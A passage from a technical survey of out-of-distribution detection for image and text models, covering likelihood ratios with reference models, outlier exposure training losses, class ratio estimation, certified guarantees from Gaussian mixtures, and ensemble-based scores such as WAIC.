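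| In-distribution model | Reference model | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 | 0.892 |
| Glow | PixelCNN++ | 0.166 | 0.534 | 0.168 |
| PixelCNN++ | Glow | 0.948 | 0.575 | 0.936 |
| PixelCNN++ | PixelCNN++ | 0.944 | 0.635 | 0.929 |

With a PixelCNN++ reference, the Glow ratio falls from 0.939 to 0.166 on SVHN, although both references learned from the same collection. To see why, let G stand for Glow, P for PixelCNN++ and T for Tiny Images. The mismatched score is a sum of two differences:

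$$\log\frac{p_{in}^{G}(x)}{p_{T}^{P}(x)} = \log\frac{p_{in}^{G}(x)}{p_{T}^{G}(x)} + \log\frac{p_{T}^{G}(x)}{p_{T}^{P}(x)}$$

The first term compares two Glow models trained on different data, which provides the useful signal. The second compares two architectures trained on the same collection, so it contains no information about the in-distribution data. PixelCNN++ predicts images better than Glow, and the researchers found that this advantage was very large on CIFAR photographs and smaller on house numbers, so the second term lowers the photographs' scores more.

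The useful signal is easily lost because it averages only 0.05 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, while the results reported in the original Glow and PixelCNN papers differ by 0.21 on the same dataset. For models trained on SVHN, the signal is much larger, and all four pairings score 1.000 on every OOD dataset.

The opposite pairing, a PixelCNN++ with a Glow reference, works well on SVHN and LSUN, so using different architectures doesn't always cause a failure. In this pairing, the second term changes sign and raises the scores of CIFAR photographs. It presumably also raises the scores of similar photographs from other sources, which would explain why the AUROC on CIFAR-100 is only 0.575, compared with 0.635 for two PixelCNN++ models. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUROC is 0.483, which is worse than guessing.

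Fine-tuning makes the two models even more similar. Starting a CIFAR-100 Glow from the Tiny Images model improved detection by about 6 percentage points over training for twice as long on CIFAR-100 alone. Schirrmeister and colleagues suggest that the more similar the two models are, the better their shared biases cancel.

### Brain scans with two references

Another reviewer of the paper by Schirrmeister and colleagues doubted that other fields, such as audio or semiconductor imaging, had anything as general as Tiny Images. The paper includes one test outside ordinary photography, with the same method but different reference data. It uses BRATS, a set of magnetic resonance scans of the brain. Different scanner settings produce four types of scan, and the researchers treated one type as in-distribution and the other three as OOD.

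| Reference data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (raw likelihood) | 0.533 |
| Tiny Images | 0.683 |
| Brain scans of all four types | 0.783 |

Even a model trained on web photographs helps with medical scans, presumably because both kinds of image contain smooth areas and edges. A reference model from the same field helps more. However, its training data include the three types that the detector has to flag, an advantage that may not be available in a real application.

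The reference data also include the in-distribution type, which may look like a mistake. Suppose that a share $w$ of the reference data is in-distribution and the rest comes from the OOD source. The ratio is then

$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{w\,p_{in}(x) + (1-w)\,p_{out}(x)} = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)}}$$

This falls as $p_{out}/p_{in}$ rises, so it ranks images in the same order as the ideal ratio for any $w$ below 1. If the three other types are equally common in the reference data and the test, two perfect models would give the best possible detector. The remaining errors must come from imperfect models or ambiguous scans.

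### A score from Glow's last scale

Schirrmeister and colleagues also proposed a score for cases where no suitable general collection exists. Their Glow model processes an image at three scales. After the first scale, half of the values become part of the latent vector and the other half go to the second scale, which splits them the same way. The last scale receives 768 of the 3,072 values, arranged on a grid of 4 × 4 positions. The log-likelihood is the sum of the contributions from each scale, and the score is the last scale's contribution alone.

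The researchers reasoned that the early scales handle local detail and the last one handles the overall content. To check this, they combined the first two scales' latent values from a house number image with the last scale's values from a CIFAR-10 photograph, and ran the flow in reverse. The resulting image showed the object from the photograph. The last scale's contributions had an average correlation of only 0.26 between Glow models trained on different datasets, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood.

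For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC values were as follows:

| OOD images | Raw, all scales | Raw, last scale | Ratio, all scales | Ratio, last scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.929 | 0.939 | 0.836 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.600 | 0.668 | 0.661 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.828 | 0.892 | 0.751 |

On SVHN, the last scale alone does almost as well as the ratio over all scales. Combining the two methods makes detection worse on SVHN and LSUN than either alone, which led a reviewer to question the reasoning behind them. Schirrmeister and colleagues reply that the shared low-level features are mostly in the first two scales, so a reference model has little to cancel in the last. That explains why subtracting the reference model doesn't help at the last scale, but not why it lowers the AUROC on SVHN from 0.929 to 0.836.

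The score requires no reference model, but these Glow models were fine-tuned from the Tiny Images model, so the experiment still used reference data. The score also depends on an architecture with several scales. On the brain scans it reached 0.592, lower than the ratio with either reference. The researchers had expected a weak result because all the types of scan show the same object.

*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) takes the idea further by not modeling pixels at all. It runs each image through a pretrained image encoder, a network that summarizes the content as a list of numbers, and fits a diffusion model to these summaries. Likelihood detects out-of-distribution images well on these summaries, though the encoder has already learned from a large image collection.

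### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Tiny Images is a flawed reference for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 because the creators of those datasets selected their photographs from it. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) removed the CIFAR images before using the collection, but *ATOM* warns that a small share of in-distribution images may remain after such cleaning. The two CIFAR datasets together have 120,000 images, so a random million images from the uncleaned collection would include only about 1,500 of them. Based on the calculation for the brain scans, a few in-distribution images in the reference should do little harm.

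A bigger concern is that CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were both drawn from Tiny Images. CIFAR-100 often serves as the OOD dataset for CIFAR-10, and a Tiny Images reference resembles it far more closely than a detector's user could expect in practice. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained classifiers to separate CIFAR-10 from each of two reference collections. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 0.948 with Tiny Images but 0.683 with OpenImages, another large set of varied photographs. The result on SVHN hardly changed (0.997 and 0.988). The training settings differed slightly, but Bitterwolf and colleagues also attribute the advantage of Tiny Images to CIFAR's origin. The Glow ratio's 0.668 on CIFAR-100 may therefore overstate how well it detects other near-OOD data.

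Tiny Images is also no longer available. Its creators had gathered the pictures automatically, using nouns from the dictionary database WordNet as categories. In June 2020, *Large image datasets* (Prabhu, 2020), written with Abeba Birhane, drew attention to offensive content in the collection. The Next Web (2020) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology removed the dataset and urged researchers to delete their copies. In a statement, the creators acknowledged derogatory categories and offensive images. They added that the collection is hard to clean by hand because people often can't recognize what such small pictures show.

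Several collections have since taken its place, mostly in work that trains classifiers on negative examples:

- OpenImages: Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank about 8.9 million of its photographs to 32 × 32 pixels. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) also switched to it.
- 300K RandomImages: a cleaned subset of Tiny Images, which *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) uses. It has the same origin as CIFAR.
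- ImageNet-RC: a shrunken version of ImageNet with 1,281,167 images in 1,000 classes, as *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) describes it.
- TIN-597: a set of 597 ImageNet classes from the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023). Its makers started with 800 classes and removed 203 that were related to CIFAR. They also keep the OOD images for training, tuning and testing strictly separate.

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for a large, varied collection of natural images. They warned that shrinking the reference images by a different method can mislead a classifier, much as the random specks in mutated copies do. They found that Tiny Images still worked somewhat better than OpenImages for CIFAR, and were still looking for an ethically acceptable equivalent. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) compared 300K RandomImages with YFCC-15M, a set of Flickr photographs,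 and linked better results to closer overlap between the reference images and the OOD test images.

### Pretrained language models as references

For text, a suitable pair of models often exists already, because developers usually take a language model trained on a huge body of general text and fine-tune it on their own documents. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used the original model as the reference for its fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on newsgroup posts and tested it on sentences from film reviews. Raw likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, while the likelihood ratio between the two models reached 1.000. This was an easy test, since *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) had already reached 1.000 with distances inside a pretrained model. On CLINC150, a near-OOD set of requests to a digital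 assistant, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.821 to 0.917.

The reversal was extreme because the newsgroup posts were much longer than the film-review sentences, and every additional word lowers a text's likelihood. Length could also affect the ratio, since its log is a sum over words. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found that comparing texts of similar length lowered another detector's AUROC on spam from 0.919 to 0.530. On spam text messages, the ratio did worse than raw likelihood, with 0.866 against 0.960. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to deliberate misspellings, which are unlike the natural language the reference model represents. Both models assign such messages low likelihood, so the ratio cancels a useful signal.

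A reference model has also helped with the related task of detecting AI-written text. Scores based on likelihood alone tend to flag informal human writing as machine-made. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), adding a reference model lowered the AUROC of this false signal from 0.78 to 0.51, about chance, but made the detector worse at recognizing text from other AI models.

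## Reference images as negative examples in training

Subtracting a reference model's log-likelihood requires two generative models at test time. Outlier exposure needs only one, because the reference images serve as negative examples in training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and applied it to image models, language models and classifiers. In each case they added a second term to the usual training loss $L$:

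$$\mathbb{E}_{x_{in}}\left[L(x_{in})\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{in},\,x_{ref}}\left[L_{OE}(x_{ref}, x_{in})\right]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the negatives count, and the form of $L_{OE}$ depends on the kind of model.

### The margin loss

For a generative model of images, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a training image with a reference image:

$$L_{OE} = \max\left\{0,\; n + \mathrm{nll}(x_{in}) - \mathrm{nll}(x_{ref})\right\}$$

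Here nll is the negative log-likelihood and $n$ is the number of pixels. The loss reaches zero once the reference image needs at least one more bit per pixel than the training image (a third of a bit per dimension for colour images). Suppose a training photograph needs 10.2 bits per pixel (3.4 per dimension) and a reference image needs 10.5. The gap is 0.3, so the loss is 0.7 per pixel. Training widens the gap until the reference image needs 11.2 bits, after which the pair adds nothing to this loss.

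The researchers took a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it for two epochs (passes through the data), with Tiny Images as the negatives. They still used the raw likelihood as the score. The last column of the table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images.

| OOD images | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms after |
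|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 | 89.8% |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 | 43.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 | 50.3% |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 | 48.9% |

Training with negative examples corrects the reversal on SVHN, but catching nearly all house numbers would still mean rejecting most ordinary photographs. The likelihood ratio of two Glow models did better on SVHN and about as well on CIFAR-100 and LSUN.

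*An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance* (2022) applies the same loss to a normalizing flow for a mobile robot's camera, with an adjustable margin in place of the pixel count. For language models, Hendrycks and colleagues used a different extra term, which trains the model to assign equal probability to every possible next word on reference text. This raised the average AUROC of a word-level model from 0.812 to 0.992.

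### A loss that uses the ratio of two models

Schirrmeister and colleagues kept the reference model and used it during training. They treat the log-ratio of the two likelihoods as the logit of a classifier, meaning the number that the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns into a probability. For a reference image, the loss is

$$L_o = -\lambda \log \sigma\left(\frac{\log p_{ref}(x_{ref}) - \log p_{in}(x_{ref})}{T}\right)$$

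It falls as the in-distribution model gives the reference image less likelihood than the reference model does.

The constant $T$ matters because an image's log-likelihood is a sum over 3,072 values. With $T = 1$, a gap of 10 between the two log-likelihoods, or only about 0.005 bits per dimension, would give a probability above 0.9999, and the loss would have almost no effect beyond that gap. With $T = 1000$, the same gap gives a probability of 0.5025, so training continues to push the two likelihoods apart. The researchers chose this value together with $\lambda = 6000$ in a short manual search.

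They compared this outlier loss with the margin loss on the same Glow architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 with negatives from Tiny Images. The table gives AUROC values for the raw likelihood and for the ratio to the Tiny Images model.

| OOD images | Score | No negatives | Margin loss | Outlier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Raw likelihood | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| SVHN | Ratio | 0.939 | 0.965 | 0.986 |
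| CIFAR-100 | Raw likelihood | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ratio | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.845 |
| LSUN | Raw likelihood | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| LSUN | Ratio | 0.892 | 0.757 | 0.941 |

After training with the outlier loss, the raw likelihood works about as well as the likelihood ratio, except on SVHN. The in-distribution model already reflects most of the comparison with the reference data, so also subtracting the reference model's log-likelihood adds little. The CIFAR-100 result probably overstates how well the method works, since the CIFAR-100 images came from Tiny Images.

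The margin loss does worse than the outlier loss throughout, and on LSUN it even reduces the ratio's performance. Schirrmeister and colleagues found it unstable, with large drops in detection late in training. They also state that their margin-loss results are substantially better than those of Hendrycks and colleagues. For raw likelihood this is true on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but on LSUN they got 0.820, compared with 0.909 in the original work. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned for only two epochs, so they may have stopped before detection began to drop.

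Negatives can also help the reference model. When Schirrmeister and colleagues trained it to give CIFAR-10 photographs low likelihood, the ratio's detection score rose to 0.990 on SVHN, 0.868 on CIFAR-100 and 0.958 on LSUN. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, the same method reached only 0.625 on CIFAR-10.

### A classifier that estimates the ratio directly

The outlier loss turns a likelihood ratio into a classifier's logit. The reverse also works, because the logit of an ideal classifier is a likelihood ratio. Suppose a classifier sees in-distribution images a share $\pi$ of the time and reference images otherwise, and let $c$ be the probability it gives to $x$ being in-distribution. The contribution of $x$ to the expected cross-entropy loss is

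$$-\pi\,p_{in}(x)\log c - (1-\pi)\,p_{ref}(x)\log(1-c)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{ref}(x)}$$

When the training data contains equal shares of in-distribution and reference images, the classifier's odds, $c/(1-c)$, equal the likelihood ratio. An image with $c = 0.9$ is therefore nine times as probable under the in-distribution source as under the reference. Unequal shares multiply the odds for every image by the same constant, which doesn't change the ranking. The classifier therefore needs examples from both sources but no density for either.

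Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call this approach "class ratio estimation". Their reference set combined 300,000 images from Tiny Images with the CIFAR-10 training images, so that the reference distribution would cover the in-distribution one. In theory, including the training images doesn't change the ranking, as the calculation for the brain scans showed. They also added noise to both the in-distribution and reference sets, which made the AUROC much more stable from one epoch to the next.

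All the AUROC values below come from models trained on CIFAR-10 with negatives from Tiny Images.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ with margin loss | 0.758 | 0.685 | 0.909 |
| Glow with outlier loss, raw likelihood | 0.955 | 0.849 | 0.949 |
| Two Glow models, each with negatives, ratio | 0.990 | 0.868 | 0.958 |
| Class ratio estimation | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.973 |

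Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' classifier easily outperformed the first method in the table and the plain Glow ratio. They did not compare it with the Glow models trained with negatives, which perform about as well. The classifier's advantage is that it needs one ordinary network instead of two generative models.

The classifier can also learn to detect OOD images from negatives that look nothing like them. With Fashion-MNIST as the training data and greyscale web photographs as the negatives, it detected MNIST digits with an AUROC of 0.973.

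Classifiers and density models are equivalent only when they are ideal. Thresholding a density amounts to comparing it with uniform noise, so Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a classifier to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise and compared it with the likelihood of a PixelCNN++. Both recognized uniform noise perfectly, but the classifier scored 0.712 on SVHN and 0.347 on LSUN, while PixelCNN++ scored 0.071 and 0.890. Uniform noise almost never resembles a photograph, so this training barely constrains how either network ranks photographs from other sources. The classifier that Ren and colleagues trained against mutated images probably had a similar problem.

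### How much class labels contribute

Outlier exposure is most common in classifiers that already sort images into $K$ labelled classes. The classifier learns to give each class a probability of $1/K$ when it sees a reference image, and the detector flags images whose most likely class has a low probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the ideal result of this training. If $c$ is again the probability that $x$ is in-distribution, the classifier gives class $y$ the probability

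$$c\;p_{in}(y \mid x) + \frac{1-c}{K}$$

The score thus combines the likelihood ratio, through $c$, with how clearly the image belongs to one class.

This combination can hide useful information. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that names the country that issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as the negatives. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the ideal classifier gives every country an equal probability for an image of that side, as it does for a poker chip. The detector therefore can't tell the two apart, although a network trained only to separate coins from chips could do so easily.

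On photographs, however, the labels help a great deal with near-OOD data. Bitterwolf and colleagues used OpenImages as the negatives for CIFAR-10 and obtained these AUROC values:

| Score | SVHN | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability, no negatives | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Separate classifier of CIFAR-10 against OpenImages, no class labels | 0.964 | 0.959 | 0.586 |
| Class probability after outlier exposure | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.900 |

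The negatives greatly improve detection of faces but add almost nothing on CIFAR-100, where nearly all of the detection performance comes from the class labels. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the classifier without class labels scored 0.501, which is chance level, while the class probability scored about 0.76 with or without negatives. A generative model trained without labels lacks this information, so its near-OOD detection depends much more on the negatives.

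### Choosing the negatives

Bitterwolf and colleagues found only minor differences between several training objectives when they used the same negatives for all of them. The choice of negatives made larger differences. Most of the evidence on that choice comes from classifiers, including the following tests by Hendrycks and colleagues:

- **Noise:** Photographs distorted with noise were useless as negatives, because the network quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else.
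- **Synthetic images:** Images from a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a critic, raised the average AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 0.881 to 0.896. Real images from Tiny Images raised it to 0.972.
- **Diversity:** With negatives from ten classes of CIFAR-100, a CIFAR-10 classifier had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 78.5%. This rose to 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50, and further classes hardly helped.
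- **Size:** Using only 50,000 images from Tiny Images made detection negligibly worse.

Negatives that resemble the training data also help, up to a point. For text, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues processed the reference sentences to look more like the training sentences, since the network could no longer rely on superficial differences. But when they gave more weight to the most difficult negatives, the classifier got better at detecting the hardest OOD images and slightly worse at detecting noise. A classifier trained only on close negatives may therefore miss simple anomalies.

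Researchers disagree about how closely negatives need to resemble the OOD data. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they need not be close, because a house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as negatives became better at detecting emojis. Zhang and Wischik suspect that real images work better than altered training images because they resemble or overlap with the OOD test sets. *PANDA* (2020) similarly assumes in its version of outlier exposure that negatives should be more similar to the anomalies than to normal data. The evidence partly supports both views, since general photographs are enough to detect house numbers and faces, but the weak results with OpenImages on CIFAR-100 suggest that near-OOD data require closer negatives.

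Overlap between the negative examples and the test set can make a detector look better than it is. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from Tiny Images, along with all other pictures from the classes in CIFAR, LSUN and Places. This doesn't remove similarities in how the pictures were collected or shrunk. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule for its benchmark. If the test uses near-OOD datasets, the negatives must come from the far-OOD group, and vice versa.

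An unlabelled pool of negatives may contain in-distribution images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes earlier methods that use clustering to find these images and reclassify them as in-distribution.

### Generating better negatives

Much recent work generates or modifies negative examples because large image collections usually contain few images just outside a particular training distribution. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes three approaches: MixOE blends training images with reference images pixel by pixel, DivOE alters reference images with adversarial perturbations, and Dream-OOD generates photorealistic outliers with a diffusion model.

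Generated images have improved since the early experiments with adversarial networks. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) compares 100,000 images generated by Dream-OOD with 300,000 real ones, using CIFAR-100 as the training data. The generated images lowered the false-positive rate from 54.3% to 40.3%, but their AUROC was slightly lower, at 0.902 against 0.913 for real images. Synthetic negatives can therefore compete with real ones, though this comparison doesn't show that they are better overall.

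*RODEO* (2025) edits training images until they fall outside the training distribution, aiming for negatives that are diverse but still close to the training data. In its tests, other ways of generating negatives did worse on both counts and produced weaker detectors. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) replaces some of the known objects in street scenes with objects generated by Stable Diffusion, and trains the detector to locate them as an additional class. The detector also assigns real unfamiliar objects to this class.

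Other methods generate feature vectors, the internal summaries that a classifier computes, instead of images. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) describes fitting a bell curve to the features of each class and drawing negatives from its tails. *BootOOD* (2025) also makes its negatives from in-distribution features, on the grounds that even a carefully chosen external collection may not match near-OOD data. However, negatives lose value when they overlap with in-distribution data, according to *ARES* (2025). *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still lists diverse and representative sampling as a key challenge. A generative model of pixels can't train on feature vectors directly, so using these methods would require a generative model of the features.

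The training target for the negatives can also vary. *AOE* (2026) argues that training a classifier to give every class the same probability on reference images suppresses differences between its predictions too strongly, so it uses softened versions of the classifier's own predictions as targets. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) learns a distance $d$ that is small for in-distribution examples and large for the negatives, and treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability that a text is in-distribution. Its negatives come from a large and varied text collection because examples that fully represent future OOD inputs are hard to find.

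### Inputs that the negatives don't cover

A detector trained with natural images as negatives can still miss unnatural ones. Fine-tuning PixelCNN++ with the margin loss on thousands of natural photographs helped little with Rademacher noise, in which every value takes one of two extremes. The model's score on this noise rose from 0.442 to only 0.565.

An attacker can also alter an OOD image to make the detector classify it as in-distribution. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) tested classifiers against this attack, using 200 images of uniform noise. They repeatedly changed each image in the direction that raised the classifier's confidence, while keeping it within a fixed distance of the original. They ran each attack for 500 steps and restarted it from 50 random points.

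A CIFAR-10 classifier trained by outlier exposure with Tiny Images detected unaltered noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988, but its AUROC on the altered noise was 0.000. It was more confident about every altered image than about the median CIFAR-10 photograph, and the same happened with the other four training datasets.

One defence is to run the attack during training and use the altered images as negatives. ACET, which does this, reached 0.999 on altered noise for CIFAR-10 and 0.958 for CIFAR-100. A stronger attack might still succeed, because the training covers only the alterations that the attack used in training produces.

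### A guarantee from two Gaussian mixtures

Meinke and Hein obtained a guarantee by modelling both the in-distribution and the reference data with densities simple enough to bound. Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), fits a mixture of 100 bell curves to each dataset and trains them together with the classifier. With equal weight on the two sources, the probability of class $y$ is

$$\hat p(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p_{in}(y \mid x)\,\hat p_{in}(x) + \frac{1}{K}\,\hat p_{ref}(x)}{\hat p_{in}(x) + \hat p_{ref}(x)}$$

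This has the same form as the ideal result of outlier exposure, but the two densities now appear explicitly. If the ratio $\hat p_{in}(x)/\hat p_{ref}(x)$ is at most $b$, no class can have a probability above

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + Kb}{1 + b}$$

whatever the neural network computes. With ten classes, the limit is 11% when $b$ is about 0.011, which means that the reference density is about 89 times the in-distribution density.

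To make $b$ small far from the data, Meinke and Hein require every reference bell curve to be at least twice as wide as the widest in-distribution one. Wide curves fall more slowly. For example, if two one-dimensional curves have the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the narrow curve's density at a distance of 6 is about three millionths of the wide curve's. As an input moves away from the training data, the ratio of in-distribution to reference density goes to zero and every class probability approaches $1/K$.

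The guarantee also covers the whole region within a distance $R$ of a given image $x_0$. Each image in this region is at most $R$ closer than $x_0$ to any in-distribution centre and at most $R$ further from any reference centre. Putting these worst-case distances into the two mixtures gives a value of $b$ that holds for every image in the region, so no attack inside it can raise the confidence above the limit.

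CCU scored 1.000 on altered noise for all five training datasets because Meinke and Hein ran the attacks inside the regions where CCU's guarantee limits confidence to 1.1 times $1/K$. It is more informative that almost all the other methods failed there on at least some datasets.

CCU's guarantee reduces performance only slightly on ordinary benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, CCU's AUROC was 0.982 on SVHN and 0.942 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.988 and 0.953 for outlier exposure. Its classification error was 5.8%, compared with 4.7% for outlier exposure and 5.6% for a plain classifier.

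However, the guarantee is useful only where the reference mixture has a much higher density than the in-distribution one. Gaussian mixtures are crude models of photographs, and an out-of-distribution photograph close to the training data may not meet this condition. Meinke and Hein would have preferred more powerful generative models, but knew of no way to control the likelihoods that VAEs or normalizing flows assign to images far from their training data.

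## Reference inputs in approximate posteriors

Meinke and Hein's guarantee requires an explicit density for the reference data. Disagreement among models drawn from an approximate posterior can also lower confidence far from the training data. The first detectors to use this disagreement with generative models were fitted without reference data, and their results varied widely between research groups. Later methods add reference inputs to control where the models disagree.

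### Subtracting the variance across models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, trained five generative models on the same data from different random starting points and treated them as draws from the posterior. Their score for an image is

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The first term is the average log-likelihood across the models, and the second is the variance of those log-likelihoods. An image therefore appears out-of-distribution if its likelihood is low or varies widely across the models. WAIC stands for the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, a statistical correction for the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data.

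The models were Glows for CIFAR-10 and VAEs for Fashion-MNIST. The table gives AUROC values.

| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood, one model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.756 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, flipped vertically | 0.506 | 0.504 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.423 | 0.766 |
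| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.568 | 0.796 |
| Fashion-MNIST | NotMNIST | 0.920 | 0.987 |

The result on SVHN puzzled the researchers, who argue that WAIC shouldn't work. They fitted ten Gaussians to slightly different subsets of the same sample and found that WAIC, like density, was highest at the centre and fell steadily outwards. It therefore can't identify a point near the centre as atypical. The trained Glows behaved differently from this toy model. The distances of SVHN and CelebA images from the centre of latent space varied more from model to model than those of CIFAR-10 images, and the variance term captured this variation.

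A rough calculation shows that a small disagreement between models is enough for WAIC to cancel SVHN's likelihood advantage over CIFAR-10. In the Glow measurements of Nalisnick and colleagues, this advantage averaged about 3,300 bits per image, or 2,290 nats. If five models agreed perfectly on CIFAR-10, a standard deviation of 48 nats on SVHN (about 0.022 bits per dimension) would cancel it, because WAIC subtracts the variance, which would be 48 squared. The score also depends on the units. In bits per dimension, the advantage would be 1.075 and the variance about 0.0005, so WAIC would be practically the same as raw likelihood.

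Choi and colleagues report that an early VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST did poorly on every OOD dataset. They fixed this by giving one term of the training objective a tenth of its usual weight, so that the VAE reproduced its inputs more faithfully. They made the change after seeing the OOD results, so the OOD images influenced the detector's settings and thus served as reference data.

In a test on credit card fraud, with models trained only on normal transactions, WAIC reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.946 for a single model and 0.991 for a classifier trained on examples of fraud.

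### Ensembles that left the reversal in place

Nalisnick and colleagues also trained five Glows on CIFAR-10, but averaged their likelihoods instead of measuring the variance. SVHN still had the higher likelihood, and the histograms looked nearly the same as for one model. Their formula for constant-volume flows predicts this, because its sign is the same for every setting of the parameters. If SVHN has the higher likelihood under every model in the ensemble, it also has the higher average. This doesn't contradict the WAIC result, since all five models can give SVHN a higher likelihood but differ in how much higher.

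Tests of WAIC itself are more damaging. Ren and colleagues used it as a baseline for their likelihood ratio, and Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019) compared it with their own method in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Both tests used five models.

| Trained on | OOD inputs | Model | Tested by | Raw likelihood | WAIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
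| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | VAE | Choi and colleagues | 0.423 | 0.766 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | PixelCNN++ | Ren and colleagues | 0.089 | 0.221 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | VAE | Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | 0.557 | 0.541 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | VAE | Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | LSTM | Ren and colleagues | 0.626 | 0.628 |

WAIC improved PixelCNN++'s detection on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, but the result was still far worse than guessing. It did not improve detection on DNA. It made detection much worse for the VAEs trained on SVHN, apparently because the likelihoods varied more between models on SVHN's house numbers than on CIFAR-10 photographs.

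None of these tests repeats the near-perfect result for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, which may hold for those models. But the score depends on how much independently trained networks differ, and five networks give a poor estimate of that. If log-likelihoods are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five networks has a standard error of about 70% of the true variance.

### A Bayesian VAE and a score for disagreement alone

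Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato left the level of the likelihood out of the score altogether. Suppose $M$ models give an image the likelihoods $p(x \mid \theta_1), \dots, p(x \mid \theta_M)$. Dividing each by their sum gives weights $w_1, \dots, w_M$ that add up to 1, and the score is

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2}$$

If all models assign the image the same likelihood, every weight is $1/M$ and the score is $M$. If one model accounts for nearly all the likelihood, the score is close to 1, which marks the image as out-of-distribution. With three models, if one likelihood is ten times each of the other two, the weights are 10/12, 1/12 and 1/12, and the score falls from 3 to 1.41. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, a factor of ten is a difference of only 0.004 bits per dimension, so the score is sensitive to very small disagreements.

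The researchers interpret the score as a measure of how much the model would learn from the image. If some parameter settings explain an image far better than others, adding it to the training set would change the posterior a great deal, whereas adding a familiar image would hardly change it.

To get the models, they sampled a VAE's parameters with stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method moves through parameter space with momentum and random noise, so it visits many plausible settings instead of stopping at one. They discarded the settings from the first pass through the data and stored one after each later pass. One variant sampled only decoders and kept a single encoder, while another sampled both.

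| Trained on | OOD images | Raw likelihood | Single encoder | Sampled encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.557 | 0.904 | 0.921 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.574 | 0.807 | 0.814 |
| Eight classes of Fashion-MNIST | The other two classes | 0.565 | 0.693 | 0.683 |

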